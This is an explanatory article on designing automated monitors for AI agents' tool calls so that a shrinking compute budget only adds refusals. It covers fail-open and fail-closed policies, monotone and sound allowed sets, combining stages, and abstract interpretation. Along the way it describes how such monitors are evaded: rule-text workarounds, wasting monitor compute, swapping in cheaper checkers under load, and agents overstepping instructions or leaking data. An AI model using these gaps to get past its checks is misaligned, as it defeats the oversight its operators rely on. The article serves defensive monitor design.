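# Designing AI monitors that refuse more, not less, when their compute budget shrinks

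## What an AI monitor does and how it runs short of compute

An AI monitor is a program or model that checks an AI system's output or proposed action before it takes effect and returns a verdict. Monitors matter most for agents, which are language models with access to tools. An agent reads the conversation so far, writes text or a tool call (such as a shell command or web request), reads what the tool returns, and repeats. Safety training alone does not reliably keep agents from taking harmful actions, and leaked data cannot be recalled, so developers check tool calls before they run.

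A monitor's budget is the compute it may use on one check, measured in time, tokens, model size or the length of input it can read. This budget varies with circumstances. A monitor that runs out must still return a result, so its designers have to decide in advance what that result will be.

### One command from proposal to verdict

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), and the agent proposes `git push --force`, a command that overwrites the branch's history on the server. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which automated checks replace most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks such a command goes through.

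Fixed rules come first. Users and administrators can write deny rules, which block a matching command, and ask rules, which always stop for a person. Other rules allow actions immediately. They allow a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, and edits inside the project directory, because version control can reverse them. If no rule covers the force push, it goes to a classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

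The classifier first answers whether to block the command with a single token, yes or no. If the answer is no, the command runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same input with written reasoning, and its second answer is final. It should block here because "clean up the PR" does not mention overwriting history. Anthropic gives this request as an example of the classifier's errors, in which it recognises the force push but accepts a vague instruction as consent. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user.

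OpenAI's Codex instead requires approval only for actions that must leave the agent's sandbox, an environment with restricted file and network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent reviews these actions. It receives a compact transcript and the exact request, and can occasionally run read-only checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7.

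*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a general description of monitors that fits both designs. A monitor has a view (the part of the record it reads), a cadence (the points at which it checks) and a scoring function that rates how suspicious the material looks. The monitor blocks when the score reaches a threshold. All three parts use compute, so a shortage can affect any of them.

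### Kinds of monitor and what they cost

Fixed rules take almost no compute, but they match a command's text rather than its effect. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning `git push` will miss `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another directory.

Probes come next in order of compute. A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model already computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) puts the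 ratio at about 760,000 for a guard model of the same size, largely because its probe reads a single layer. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 tiny classifiers of this general type at once and kept 97–98% of the model's normal throughput. Probes save this much compute only when the activations are already available. If the text must be replayed through a second model to get them, that takes a full extra pass.

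Small classifiers are separate language models, typically with a few billion parameters, that label text as safe or unsafe. They tend to be somewhat more accurate than probes. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the guard model ranked a random harmful response above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time, against 98.2% for the best probe. Anthropic's 2025 system of classifiers increased compute use by 23%. Its 2026 successor runs a probe on all traffic and sends only about 5.5% to a classifier. This reduces the overhead to 3.5% of the overhead of the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison.

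A large general model needs far more compute, with or without written reasoning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that using a monitor as capable as the monitored model to check every interaction could double the total cost. Their probes were over 10,000 times cheaper than their language-model monitors. Calling Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything and had a slightly lower error rate, though the error bars were wide. The reviewer in Codex is GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model, set to low effort. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user wanted.

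People are the slowest monitors, and on routine prompts they may also be the weakest. Without automated review, each of the 720 reviewed actions in OpenAI's snapshot would have interrupted someone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Still, the result is consistent with Anthropic's figures from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that the problem is the stream of small requests more than human judgement.

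### How a budget shrinks

The simplest way for a monitor to run short of compute is to hit a time limit. Monitors have time limits because an agent does no work while it waits for a verdict, and because users bypass defences that are slow or noisy, as OpenAI notes in a discussion of its code-review agent. A reasoning model will sometimes reach the limit before it finishes reasoning. Codex's agent is told, correctly, that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe, but a timeout does not prove the action safe either.

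A monitor can run short of compute when more traffic looks suspicious than its operator planned for. Suppose an operator buys enough machines to run a compute-heavy second check on 5.5% of traffic. If the suspicious share doubles to 11%, perhaps because many users start a new kind of task, half of those checks must be delayed, shortened or skipped. Human attention declines in a similar way. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

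A transcript can also be too long for the monitor to read. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), report that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. If a transcript exceeds the context window (the longest input a model accepts), part of it must be left out, but quality can fall well before that limit. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the dangerous actions, three leading models missed those actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The effect varies between monitors. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that two of seven monitors with near-perfect results on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and that their short-session scores did not predict this. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues, one standard kind of probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in very long ones, while Gemini 2.5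 Flash missed 9% and 6%, respectively.

Sometimes the operator swaps in a cheaper model. The same tests included Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which missed 55% of the attacks in long prompts. It also wrongly flagged 26% of short harmless questions about computer security, against 14% for Flash. The weaker model made more mistakes of both kinds, so it was not more cautious. A person can also replace the model. When auto mode is unavailable, Anthropic starts a Claude Code session in manual mode, so the user has to answer every permission prompt again.

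Finally, an operator may check only a sample. *Classifier Context Rot* found that running the monitor at more points along a transcript helped it catch malicious actions while they were still recent, so spacing the checks out loses some of that benefit. Sampling is also more likely to miss harm that unfolds quickly. Pramod and colleagues measured the stretch from an agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the attacker's goal. The median was ten messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, but only two when a malicious instruction had arrived through a tool's output. A monitor that checks every fifth message is certain to check during a ten-message stretch but has only a two-in-five chance of checking during a two-message one.

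### False positives and false negatives

A monitor can block a harmless action (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions blocked, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions let through. Anthropic measured the full Claude Code classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, which it treated as harmless, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. As counts, the results come to this:

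| | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 40 | 9,960 | 0.4% false positives |
| 1,000 attempts to leak data | 943 | 57 | 5.7% false negatives |

Real misbehaviour proved harder to catch. On 52 occasions when an agent had actually overstepped its instructions, the classifier let 17% through.

The two rates are shares of different groups, dangerous actions and harmless ones, and dangerous actions are rare. Given ten dangerous actions and 10,000 harmless ones, a monitor with the rates in the table would stop about nine of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones, so about four blocks in five would be mistakes. Developers therefore set thresholds to limit mistaken blocks. Kramár and colleagues, for example, gave errors on ordinary, unrelated requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. That is sensible for a service with many users,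 but it means the monitor usually lets doubtful cases through.

### Failing open, closed and conservatively

A check that stops early has not shown whether the action is safe. So a monitor needs three verdicts: shown safe, found unsafe and unknown. At a given budget, the actions it lets through form its allowed set and the rest form its refusal set. Whether the monitor allows or refuses unknown actions determines how these sets change as the budget shrinks.

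When a check does not complete, a monitor that fails open lets everything through, and one that fails closed blocks everything. A monitor that fails conservative withdraws permissions step by step as its compute shrinks, so that it never allows an action with less compute that it would refuse with more.

For example, a monitor's full check might take 20 seconds when it reviews an ordinary `git push` of new work to the project's own repository. In the first 5 seconds, it confirms the destination and checks that the command has no force flag and the files contain no passwords. We assume this is enough to show that an ordinary push is safe. With no time at all, the monitor can only check the command against a fixed list of read-only commands, which doesn't include a push.

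| Policy | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | No time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | allow | allow | allow |
| Fail closed | allow | block | block |
| Fail conservative | allow | allow | block |

Failing open looks best on this harmless command. But if the command is the force push from the first example, and the full check refuses it, a monitor that fails open blocks it with a 20-second budget and runs it with a 5-second one, so the command gets through when the server is busy. Failing closed and failing conservative both refuse it at every budget, so they are safe in the same sense. However, failing closed discards whatever the check established in the first 5 seconds, and so loses a good deal of useful work.

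In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", covers cases where nobody has decided whether to allow access. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Designers should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars*. The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions that permit it. Part of the reasoning is that some cases will always be overlooked in a large system, and an overlooked case does less damage if the system denies access.

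Many AI monitors rest on exclusion, meaning they allow an action unless they find a reason to block it. The scheme of Pramod and colleagues blocks an action only when its suspicion score reaches a threshold, so if no score arrives, the action goes ahead unless somebody has written a separate rule for that case. Approval at a sandbox boundary instead holds the command until it is approved. The program around an exclusion-based monitor can provide the same protection. Claude Code, for example, denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle, a missing decision should mean refusal, but the principle doesn't settle how much a monitor may permit based on a half-finished check.

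## The condition: less compute may only enlarge the set of refusals

How much a monitor may permit on a half-finished check depends on two conditions. Write A(b) for the set of actions a monitor allows at budget b, and S for the set of actions that really are safe. A monitor is monotone if extra compute never removes a permission:

if b ≤ b′, then A(b) ⊆ A(b′).

A monitor that fails conservative follows this rule, so less compute can only add refusals. A monitor is sound if it allows only safe actions at every budget:

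A(b) ⊆ S for every b.

Neither condition implies the other. A rule that blocks commands beginning `git push --force` and allows everything else is monotone, because it works the same way at every budget. It is unsound, because `git -C <dir> push --force` gets past it. A monitor can also be sound without being monotone. Suppose a monitor with one second allows only commands on a list of read-only commands, but with a minute it instead allows only commands whose effects it has traced to the end. Both methods allow only safe commands. But a text search through a huge folder is on the list and takes more than a minute to trace, so the monitor allows it with one second and refuses it with a minute.

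If a monitor is monotone, and sound at its largest budget B, then A(b) ⊆ A(B) ⊆ S for every smaller budget b, so it is sound at those budgets too. Its developers therefore need to establish soundness only for the full check. Monotonicity also helps when nobody can establish soundness, as with language models. Any dangerous action that a monotone monitor allows during a shortage would also have passed the full check, so an attacker gains nothing by wasting the monitor's compute. However, a monitor that refuses everything is both monotone and sound, so meeting these conditions doesn't make a monitor useful.

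Access-control researchers reached nearly the same condition by considering missing facts. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, call a policy language safe if an incomplete request gains access only when the complete request would. In such a language, the facts in a request must be true but need not be complete. Without this property, a user can gain access by leaving out a fact, which Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, call an attribute-hiding attack. For example, a company might let its staff read confidential files unless they also work for a competitor. A request that lists both employers is denied, but the same request without the competitor is granted. A monitor that stops halfway through a transcript can make the same mistake even if no one hides anything, because it may not reach the fact that would have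 made it refuse.

### Why "unknown" has to count as a refusal

The three verdicts (shown safe, found unsafe and unknown) have a counterpart in runtime verification, which checks a running system against a rule. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) introduced the values true, false and inconclusive for a system only partly observed. Further observation cannot change a true or false verdict. For example, the verdict is false once the system reaches a bad state that the rule forbids, and true once it reaches a good state that the rule requires it to reach eventually. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats the inconclusive value as a placeholder for a verdict that does not exist yet.

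Suppose that once a monitor finds an action safe or unsafe at budget b, the finding stays the same at any larger budget b′. If the monitor allows only actions it has shown safe, it is monotone, because every action it allows at b is also allowed at b′, so less compute can only add refusals. If it also allows unknown actions, it refuses only those it has found unsafe. More compute can then add actions to the refused set but can't remove any, so less compute can only enlarge the allowed set, which is the opposite of what the condition requires.

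Monitors should still distinguish "unknown" from "found unsafe", because the two call for different next steps. In the robot-control system of *AGM* (2026), a fault in the checking service produces a special marker in place of a verdict. The robot then holds, and the system retries after a pause. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a gate for agents' work that returns PASS, REJECT or INCAPACITY, and restricts INCAPACITY to malformed calls and missing or unreadable reference files. If an agent hands in an empty file, the gate must return REJECT, because finding nothing to check is a result. Otherwise, an agent could turn a failure into an "unknown" by submitting nothing.

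Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a checker that translates a chatbot's answer into logic and compares it with a company's written rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, VALID means the rules prove the claims, and INVALID means the claims break the rules. Several other results leave the question open. SATISFIABLE means the claims could be true or false depending on facts nobody has supplied, and TOO_COMPLEX means the input held too much to process, which AWS elsewhere ties to the checker's latency limits. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checker blocks nothing itself but returns its findings for the customer's application to act on. An application that withholds only INVALID answers would therefore send out every answer the checker had no time to finish checking.

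### Looking for danger and proving safety

Suppose a monitor has to scan 40 files for passwords before an agent uploads them, and it stops after ten, having found none. A monitor that refuses only when it finds a password will allow the upload, while one that refuses until it has shown there are no passwords will still refuse, because it has 30 files left to read. Both versions do the same work and agree after all 40 files, so they differ only in what they conclude when they stop early.

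*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs and must keep out any that would ever perform a forbidden operation. Running a program long enough will expose any violation, but a clean run of any length doesn't rule out a violation at the next step unless the program has stopped or returned to an earlier state. A search for violations may therefore never finish if the program could run forever.

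Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Each test ran a program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if nothing bad had happened. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, the longest tested, an 8-step test passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. No test of 128 steps or more passed an unsafe program of any length. So even a short test works quite well on random programs, but anyone who writes a program can choose when it does something unsafe. One test program looked for a square number of at least one million and performed the forbidden operation when it found one, at step 1,001, so any shorter test would have passed it. Another looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It passed tests of up to a million steps, but it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

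Pérez-Acle recommends stating requirements, where possible, as something a program visibly does, because this can make compliance easier to prove. For example, a finite record can show that a program obtained a signed approval before its first write, but not that it will never take a given action.

### Combining stages

Most monitors have several stages. A clearing stage can only turn a block into an allow, and a flagging stage can only turn an allow into a block. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a clearing stage. By default a person must approve every irreversible tool call, and only verifying the agent's instructions in advance removes that step. If the verification never happens, the person must still approve each call. The written review in Claude Code's classifier is also a clearing stage, since it runs only on commands that the quick check has blocked.

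Clearing stages are easy to combine. Let Cᵢ be the set of actions that stage i clears when it finishes. The monitor starts by refusing everything, so its allowed set is the union of the Cᵢ for the finished stages. If every stage that finishes under a smaller budget also finishes under a larger one, the monitor with the larger budget allows all the same actions and perhaps more. The monitor is therefore monotone, and if each Cᵢ contains only safe actions, it is also sound.

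The condition in that argument may not hold. A scheduler might run a fast stage when it has two seconds but start with a slow, thorough one when it has ten. If the slow stage then uses all ten seconds, the fast stage finishes only on the smaller budget. Running the stages in the same order every time, fastest first, avoids this.

Flagging stages need more care. Let Fⱼ be the set of actions that flagging stage j blocks. A monitor that removes only the flags it has found so far will lose permissions each time another flagging stage finishes, so it is not monotone. The remedy is to allow nothing until every required flagging stage has finished:

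A(b) = ∅ while any required flagging stage is unfinished; afterwards, A(b) = (union of the finished Cᵢ) minus (union of all the Fⱼ).

This works because A(b) is contained in A(b′) whenever b ≤ b′. If some required flagging stage is unfinished at b, A(b) is empty and so is contained in A(b′). Otherwise, all the required stages have finished at both budgets, so the monitor subtracts the same flags at each, and the union it subtracts them from is at least as large at b′. Different actions can require different flagging stages, as long as the choice does not depend on the budget.

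Cedar, an open-source language for access rules, shows how a flagging stage can drop out. AWS uses it to control which tools an agent may call. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar denies every call by default, a "permit" rule can allow a call, and any matching "forbid" rule overrides the permits. One of its examples permits a user called John to process refunds under $500. Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids refunds to frozen accounts, and one account's record has no "frozen" field. The forbid rule produces an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, so John's refund to that account goes through.

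*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same behaviour. The developers debated other error modes, according to a comment in Cedar's source code, but skipping is still the only one. The error here comes from missing data rather than a lack of compute, but a monitor that skips an unfinished flagging stage makes the same mistake. Cedar's validator can catch many such errors in advance. The company could also move the condition into the permit rule, so that John may refund an account only if its record has a "frozen" field and the field is false. An error then removes the permission, and the call fails.

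*Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (Crampton and Morisset, 2012) identifies a similar problem in XACML, a standard language for access rules. When one part of a policy returns "allow" and another is inconclusive, XACML's "deny overrides" method returns "allow", whereas the paper's own version of "and" returns "inconclusive". A policy is monotone if filling in an unknown input never overturns a definite result. The paper proves that a policy is monotone if each of its operators is, so a designer can check the operators one at a time.

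The monotone language leaves out an operator that turns "inconclusive" into "deny", because using it in the middle of a calculation can result in permission. Suppose a rule allows an upload if its destination is not public, and the lookup that tests for a public destination returns "no" when it times out. The "not" reverses that answer, so the rule allows the upload. The monitor should keep "unknown" throughout the calculation and turn it into a refusal only at the end.

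### Swapping in a cheaper monitor

An operator under heavy load may switch to a monitor that uses less compute instead of cutting the usual monitor's check short. Monotonicity then requires the replacement to allow only what the usual monitor allows, and soundness does not guarantee that. Two of the checkers that Pérez-Acle built show why. The first clears a program if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in its text. The second runs the program and clears it if it stops within 1,000 steps without performing the operation. Both are sound, but a program that harmlessly counts forever passes the first and fails the second. If the operator normally uses the second checker and switches to the first under load, the counting program gets through only when the system is busy.

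With sound checkers this does no harm. But learned monitors make mistakes, and a stricter one can make different mistakes. Suppose a large model allows 9,500 of 10,000 actions and a small one allows 9,000, but the large model would refuse 50 of those 9,000. The small model blocks twice as many actions, yet those 50 get through only when the system is under load and the small model is in use. An agent that keeps retrying will eventually try one at such a time. Error rates alone would not reveal the 50 actions, so the operator has to compare the two models action by action.

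Sometimes the miss rates alone are enough to show that switching to a cheaper monitor violates the condition. In the tests by Kramár and colleagues described earlier, the share of attacks missed in long prompts was 49 percentage points higher for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite than for Flash. Even if Flash Lite missed every attack that Flash missed, it would also miss about half of all the attacks that were tested, which Flash would have caught.

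One way to make a swap safe is to choose a replacement checker that uses less compute and clears only a subset of what the usual one clears. Pérez-Acle's text-reading checker has a stricter version that also refuses any program with a loop, so replacing the ordinary version with the strict one is monotone. Another way is to run the small model at every budget and let it clear actions even when the large model is available. The swap is then monotone because the full-budget allowed set contains everything the small model allows, including the actions it allows by mistake. This makes sense only if the operator would trust the small model to clear actions even at full budget.

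### Five actions and three stages

The composition rules are easier to see in an example. A coding agent proposes five actions:

- *read*: open a file in the project
- *push*: send new work to the project's own repository
- *leak*: the same, but one of the files contains a password
- *force*: overwrite the history of a shared branch without the user's consent
- *script*: run a new program that the agent has just written, which happens to be harmless

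The monitor has three stages. A list of read-only commands clears *read*. A destination check clears any non-force push to the project's own repository, so it clears both *push* and *leak*. A password scan flags *leak*. The monitor requires the scan only for anything that leaves the machine, so *read* does not need it.

The stages may run in parallel, so a cut-off can leave any combination of them finished. A stage that stops partway counts as unfinished. The table gives the allowed set under three policies: one that waits for the scan, one that skips the scan if it has not finished, and one that allows everything the scan has not flagged.

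| Finished stages | Wait for the scan | Skip an unfinished scan | Allow unless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing | all five |
| list | read | read | all five |
| destination | nothing | push, leak | all five |
| scan | nothing | nothing | all but leak |
| list, destination | read | read, push, leak | all five |
| list, scan | read | read | all but leak |
| destination, scan | push | push | all but leak |
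| all three | read, push | read, push | all but leak |

Under the waiting policy, finishing another stage never removes an action from the allowed set. The skipping policy gives the same result in six of the eight rows, including the last one, so a test with plenty of time would not reveal the difference. But the skipping policy lets the password out when the destination check finishes before the scan. Running the scan first would prevent this, unless the scan crashed. The third policy allows more actions when fewer stages have finished, and it allows the force push in every row because no stage checks for one.

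### Why some safe actions stay refused

Even with all three stages finished, the waiting policy refuses the harmless script. A better stage might clear it, but no set of stages can clear every safe program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples that matter for agents: whether an agent uses only approved interfaces, and whether it stays within its refund limit.

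Suppose a monitor always finishes, passes every safe program and passes no unsafe one. For any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the original on that input where it can affect nothing, then deletes a database. The new program is unsafe if the original stops, and safe if the original runs forever, because the deletion is then never reached. The monitor's verdict on the new program would therefore show whether the original stops on that input.

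No algorithm can settle that for every program, as Alan Turing proved, so the checker cannot exist. If an algorithm could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. In its example, an agent runs a harmless tool and, if the tool finishes, asks for a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe if and only if the tool finishes, so a general checker can fail even on an agent with a two-step plan.

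A checker therefore cannot do all three of these things: always finish, pass every safe program, and pass no unsafe one. A monitor with a budget has to finish, and a sound monitor passes nothing unsafe, so a sound monitor with a budget must refuse some safe programs. A larger budget can reduce these refusals but never remove them all. Pérez-Acle proves that no sound method can clear every safe program, even with unlimited time to search for a proof. For any sound checker, he constructs a program that searches for the checker's proof of the program's own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The checker can never clear this program, since clearing it would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe, but the checker still refuses it. For four actual checkers, such a program needed fewer than 950 characters beyond the checker's own code.

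Real programs run on finite machines with time limits, so a monitor can check a program limited to T steps by running it in a sandbox for T steps. But Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some programs. Franco and Gershenson find that deciding an agent's safety remains intractable even with limits on its context, values and running time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A monitor with much less compute than the program it checks will still have to refuse some safe programs.

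These are worst cases, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Sound methods settled 98.2% of the safety questions, without errors, on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in Pérez-Acle's test language. A monitor can also check many agent actions without predicting what unfamiliar code will do. A plain `git push`, for example, does much the same thing every time.

A monitor also does not have to clear every safe action. Pérez-Acle suggests choosing a set O of actions that the monitor must allow, then building a checkable allowed set A so that O ⊆ A ⊆ S. For a coding agent, O might include reading project files, running the existing tests and pushing to the agent's own branch. The developers would give each of these actions a fixed, recognisable form and a clearing stage that checks for that form. If an action must stay available during a compute shortage, its clearing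 stage and any flagging stage the action requires must finish within the smallest budget the monitor will ever have.

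## How static analysis stays sound when it is cut short

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A monitor could use it as a clearing stage for code an agent has just written, such as the harmless script that stayed refused in the earlier example. The main theory behind sound static analysis is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. It explains when an analysis that has run out of time can still clear a program.

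### Describing every run at once

A concrete state of a program is the line it has reached and the exact value of every variable, such as "at the top of the loop, with x = 7". Even a short program can pass through too many states to list. An abstract description replaces a set of states with something simpler. For example, interval analysis keeps only the lowest and highest values that each variable can have, so it describes the values 2, 3 and 7 as [2, 7].

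That interval also contains 4, 5 and 6, which never occur. It is an over-approximation, meaning it includes everything the program could do and possibly more. If nothing in the over-approximation breaks a rule, the program cannot break the rule either. If something does, the program may still be safe, so the verdict is unknown.

The analysis runs the program on descriptions of values, here intervals, instead of on the values themselves. Adding 1 to [2, 7] gives [3, 8]. A test such as `x < 5` splits [2, 7] into [2, 4] for the branch where the test succeeds and [5, 7] for the one where it fails. When two branches meet again, the analysis takes their join, the smallest interval that contains both. The join of [0, 1] and [6, 9] is [0, 9], which includes the values 2 to 5 even though neither interval contained them.

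Loops are harder because the values at the top of a loop depend on the values at the bottom, which depend on those at the top. The analysis goes round the loop until another round no longer changes the description. Such a description is called a fixpoint, and a loop can have several. Cousot (2009), in *An Informal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation*, gives the example of a counter that starts at 1 and rises forever. "At least 1" and "any whole number" are both fixpoints and both true of every run, but "at least 1" is more useful because it allows fewer values.

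### A counter that stops at 1000

Consider a counter that starts at 0 and rises while it is below 1000:

```
x = 0
while x < 1000:
    x = x + 1
```

Let X be the interval of values that x can have at the top of the loop, just before the test. A value arrives there either from the first line, as 0, or from the loop body, as one more than a value below 1000. One round of the analysis therefore computes

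F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ [−∞, 999]) + 1),

where ⊔ is the join and ⊓ keeps only the overlap of two intervals.

Plain iteration starts from the empty description and applies F repeatedly. The results are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, up to [0, 1000] after 1,001 rounds. The next round changes nothing, because the body runs only for values up to 999. The answer is exact, but the analysis needs about as many rounds as the program itself and would never finish if the counter had no limit.

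The widening operator, written ∇, forces the analysis to finish by jumping to a coarser description. In the standard version for intervals, which Jeon (2025) sets out in lecture slides, the operator compares the old interval with the new one and sends any bound that has moved outwards to infinity. In the second round, the upper bound of our counter moves from 0 to 1, so

[0, 0] ∇ [0, 1] = [0, ∞].

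A third round computes F([0, ∞]) = [0, 0] ⊔ [1, 1000] = [0, 1000]. This interval lies inside [0, ∞], so the upward phase ends.

Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision. It replaces an infinite bound with the bound that F just computed, which turns [0, ∞] into [0, 1000]. The analysis reaches the exact answer in three rounds instead of 1,002. It also shows that x is exactly 1000 after the loop, since the loop ends only when x is at least 1000. Widening alone would establish only that x is 1000 or more.

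Cousot traces a similar loop that runs while x is at most 100. Plain iteration raises the upper bound on x one step at a time to 101, while widening raises it almost at once to 1,073,741,823, the largest number the analyser can hold.

### Stopping on the way up and on the way down

If time runs out after ten rounds of plain iteration, the description is [0, 9], although the counter goes up to 1000. If a rule forbids x from reaching 500, a monitor that relied on [0, 9] would clear a program that breaks the rule. Unfinished upward iteration covers only the first few steps of a run, so it has the same weakness as the short test runs in Pérez-Acle's experiment.

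The same mistake is possible inside a much larger analysis. *Memory-Efficient Fixpoint Computation* (Kim, Venet and Thakur, 2020) discusses when an analyser may check an assertion, a condition that should hold at a given point in the program. If the assertion is inside a loop, checking it the first time the analysis reaches it can give a wrong result, because the description of the loop is still growing.

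If time runs out just after the third round of the widened analysis, before narrowing, the analysis returns the description [0, ∞]. This is coarse, but it includes every value the program can reach, because F([0, ∞]) lies inside [0, ∞] and so no step of the program can lead out of it. We call a description D closed if F(D) ⊆ D.

The proof that closed descriptions are sound assumes only that adding states to F's input never removes states from its output: if X ⊆ Y, then F(X) ⊆ F(Y). Rₙ denotes the set of states that n rounds of plain iteration find, so R₀ = ∅ and Rₙ₊₁ = F(Rₙ). Every state the program can reach is in some Rₙ.

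1. *A closed description contains every reachable state.* R₀ is empty, so it lies inside D. If Rₙ ⊆ D, then Rₙ₊₁ = F(Rₙ) ⊆ F(D) ⊆ D. By induction, every Rₙ lies inside D.
2. *Refining a closed description gives another closed description.* Since F(D) ⊆ D, applying F to both sides gives F(F(D)) ⊆ F(D). So F(D) is closed too, and by step 1 it contains every reachable state.

The analysis can therefore keep applying F to get D ⊇ F(D) ⊇ F(F(D)) ⊇ …. Each description in this sequence is sound and no coarser than the one before, so the analysis can stop at any of them. Cousot gives essentially this argument and adds that the result of narrowing must lie between F(D) and D. In practice, F may add states that never occur, as interval joins do, but the argument still works as long as F never loses a state that does occur.

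This gives a monitor both properties it needs. Let D_b be the description at budget b, and let the monitor allow a program only if D_b lies inside the set P of permitted behaviour. The monitor is sound because D_b contains everything the program can do. It is monotone because a larger budget b′ gives D_b′ ⊆ D_b, so any program allowed at b is also allowed at b′. Until the upward phase has finished, the monitor must use the description "any state", which is always closed and almost never fits inside P.

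Skipping the upward phase and refining directly from "any state" is sound, but the result can stop improving too early. For the counter, F([−∞, ∞]) is [−∞, 1000], and applying F again gives the same interval, so this method never rules out negative values of x. The widened analysis does rule them out, because it starts from 0 and the lower bound never moves.

### A script that deletes files

An agent proposes to run this script, which deletes numbered files from a project's build folder:

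```
i = 0
while i < 1000:
    name = "out_" + str(i) + ".o"
    delete("build/" + name)
    i = i + 1
```

The user has agreed to deletions only inside `build`. The monitor works backwards from the delete command and treats anything it has not yet analysed as unknown.

| Budget | Paths the script might delete | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | any path | unknown, so refuse |
| Enough to read the delete command | `build/` followed by any text | unknown, so refuse |
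| Enough to analyse `name` and the loop | `build/out_N.o`, with N from 0 to 999 | shown safe, so allow |

The description in the middle row allows `name` to be `../src/main.c`. Because `..` means the parent folder, the script would then delete a source file outside `build`. With the largest budget, the monitor can determine that `name` consists of `out_`, a whole number and `.o`, so it contains no slash and the path cannot leave `build`.

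The monitor does not need narrowing for this. Widening gives [0, ∞] for `i` at the top of the loop, but the test `i < 1000` comes before the delete command and cuts the interval to [0, 999]. The user's rule does not require even that much precision, because if the monitor stopped before applying the test, N could be any whole number from 0 up and every path would still be inside the folder. The exact range would matter only if the user had agreed to delete just those thousand files.

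Suppose that, before the delete command, the agent adds a line that sets `name` to `../src/main.c` when `i` is 500. A monitor that follows the loop for ten rounds checks only `out_0.o` to `out_9.o` and finds nothing wrong. The monitor in the table refuses at every budget. With the two smaller budgets, it refuses because part of the path is unknown. With the largest, it refuses because the interval for `i` contains 500, so the set of possible names includes the source file.

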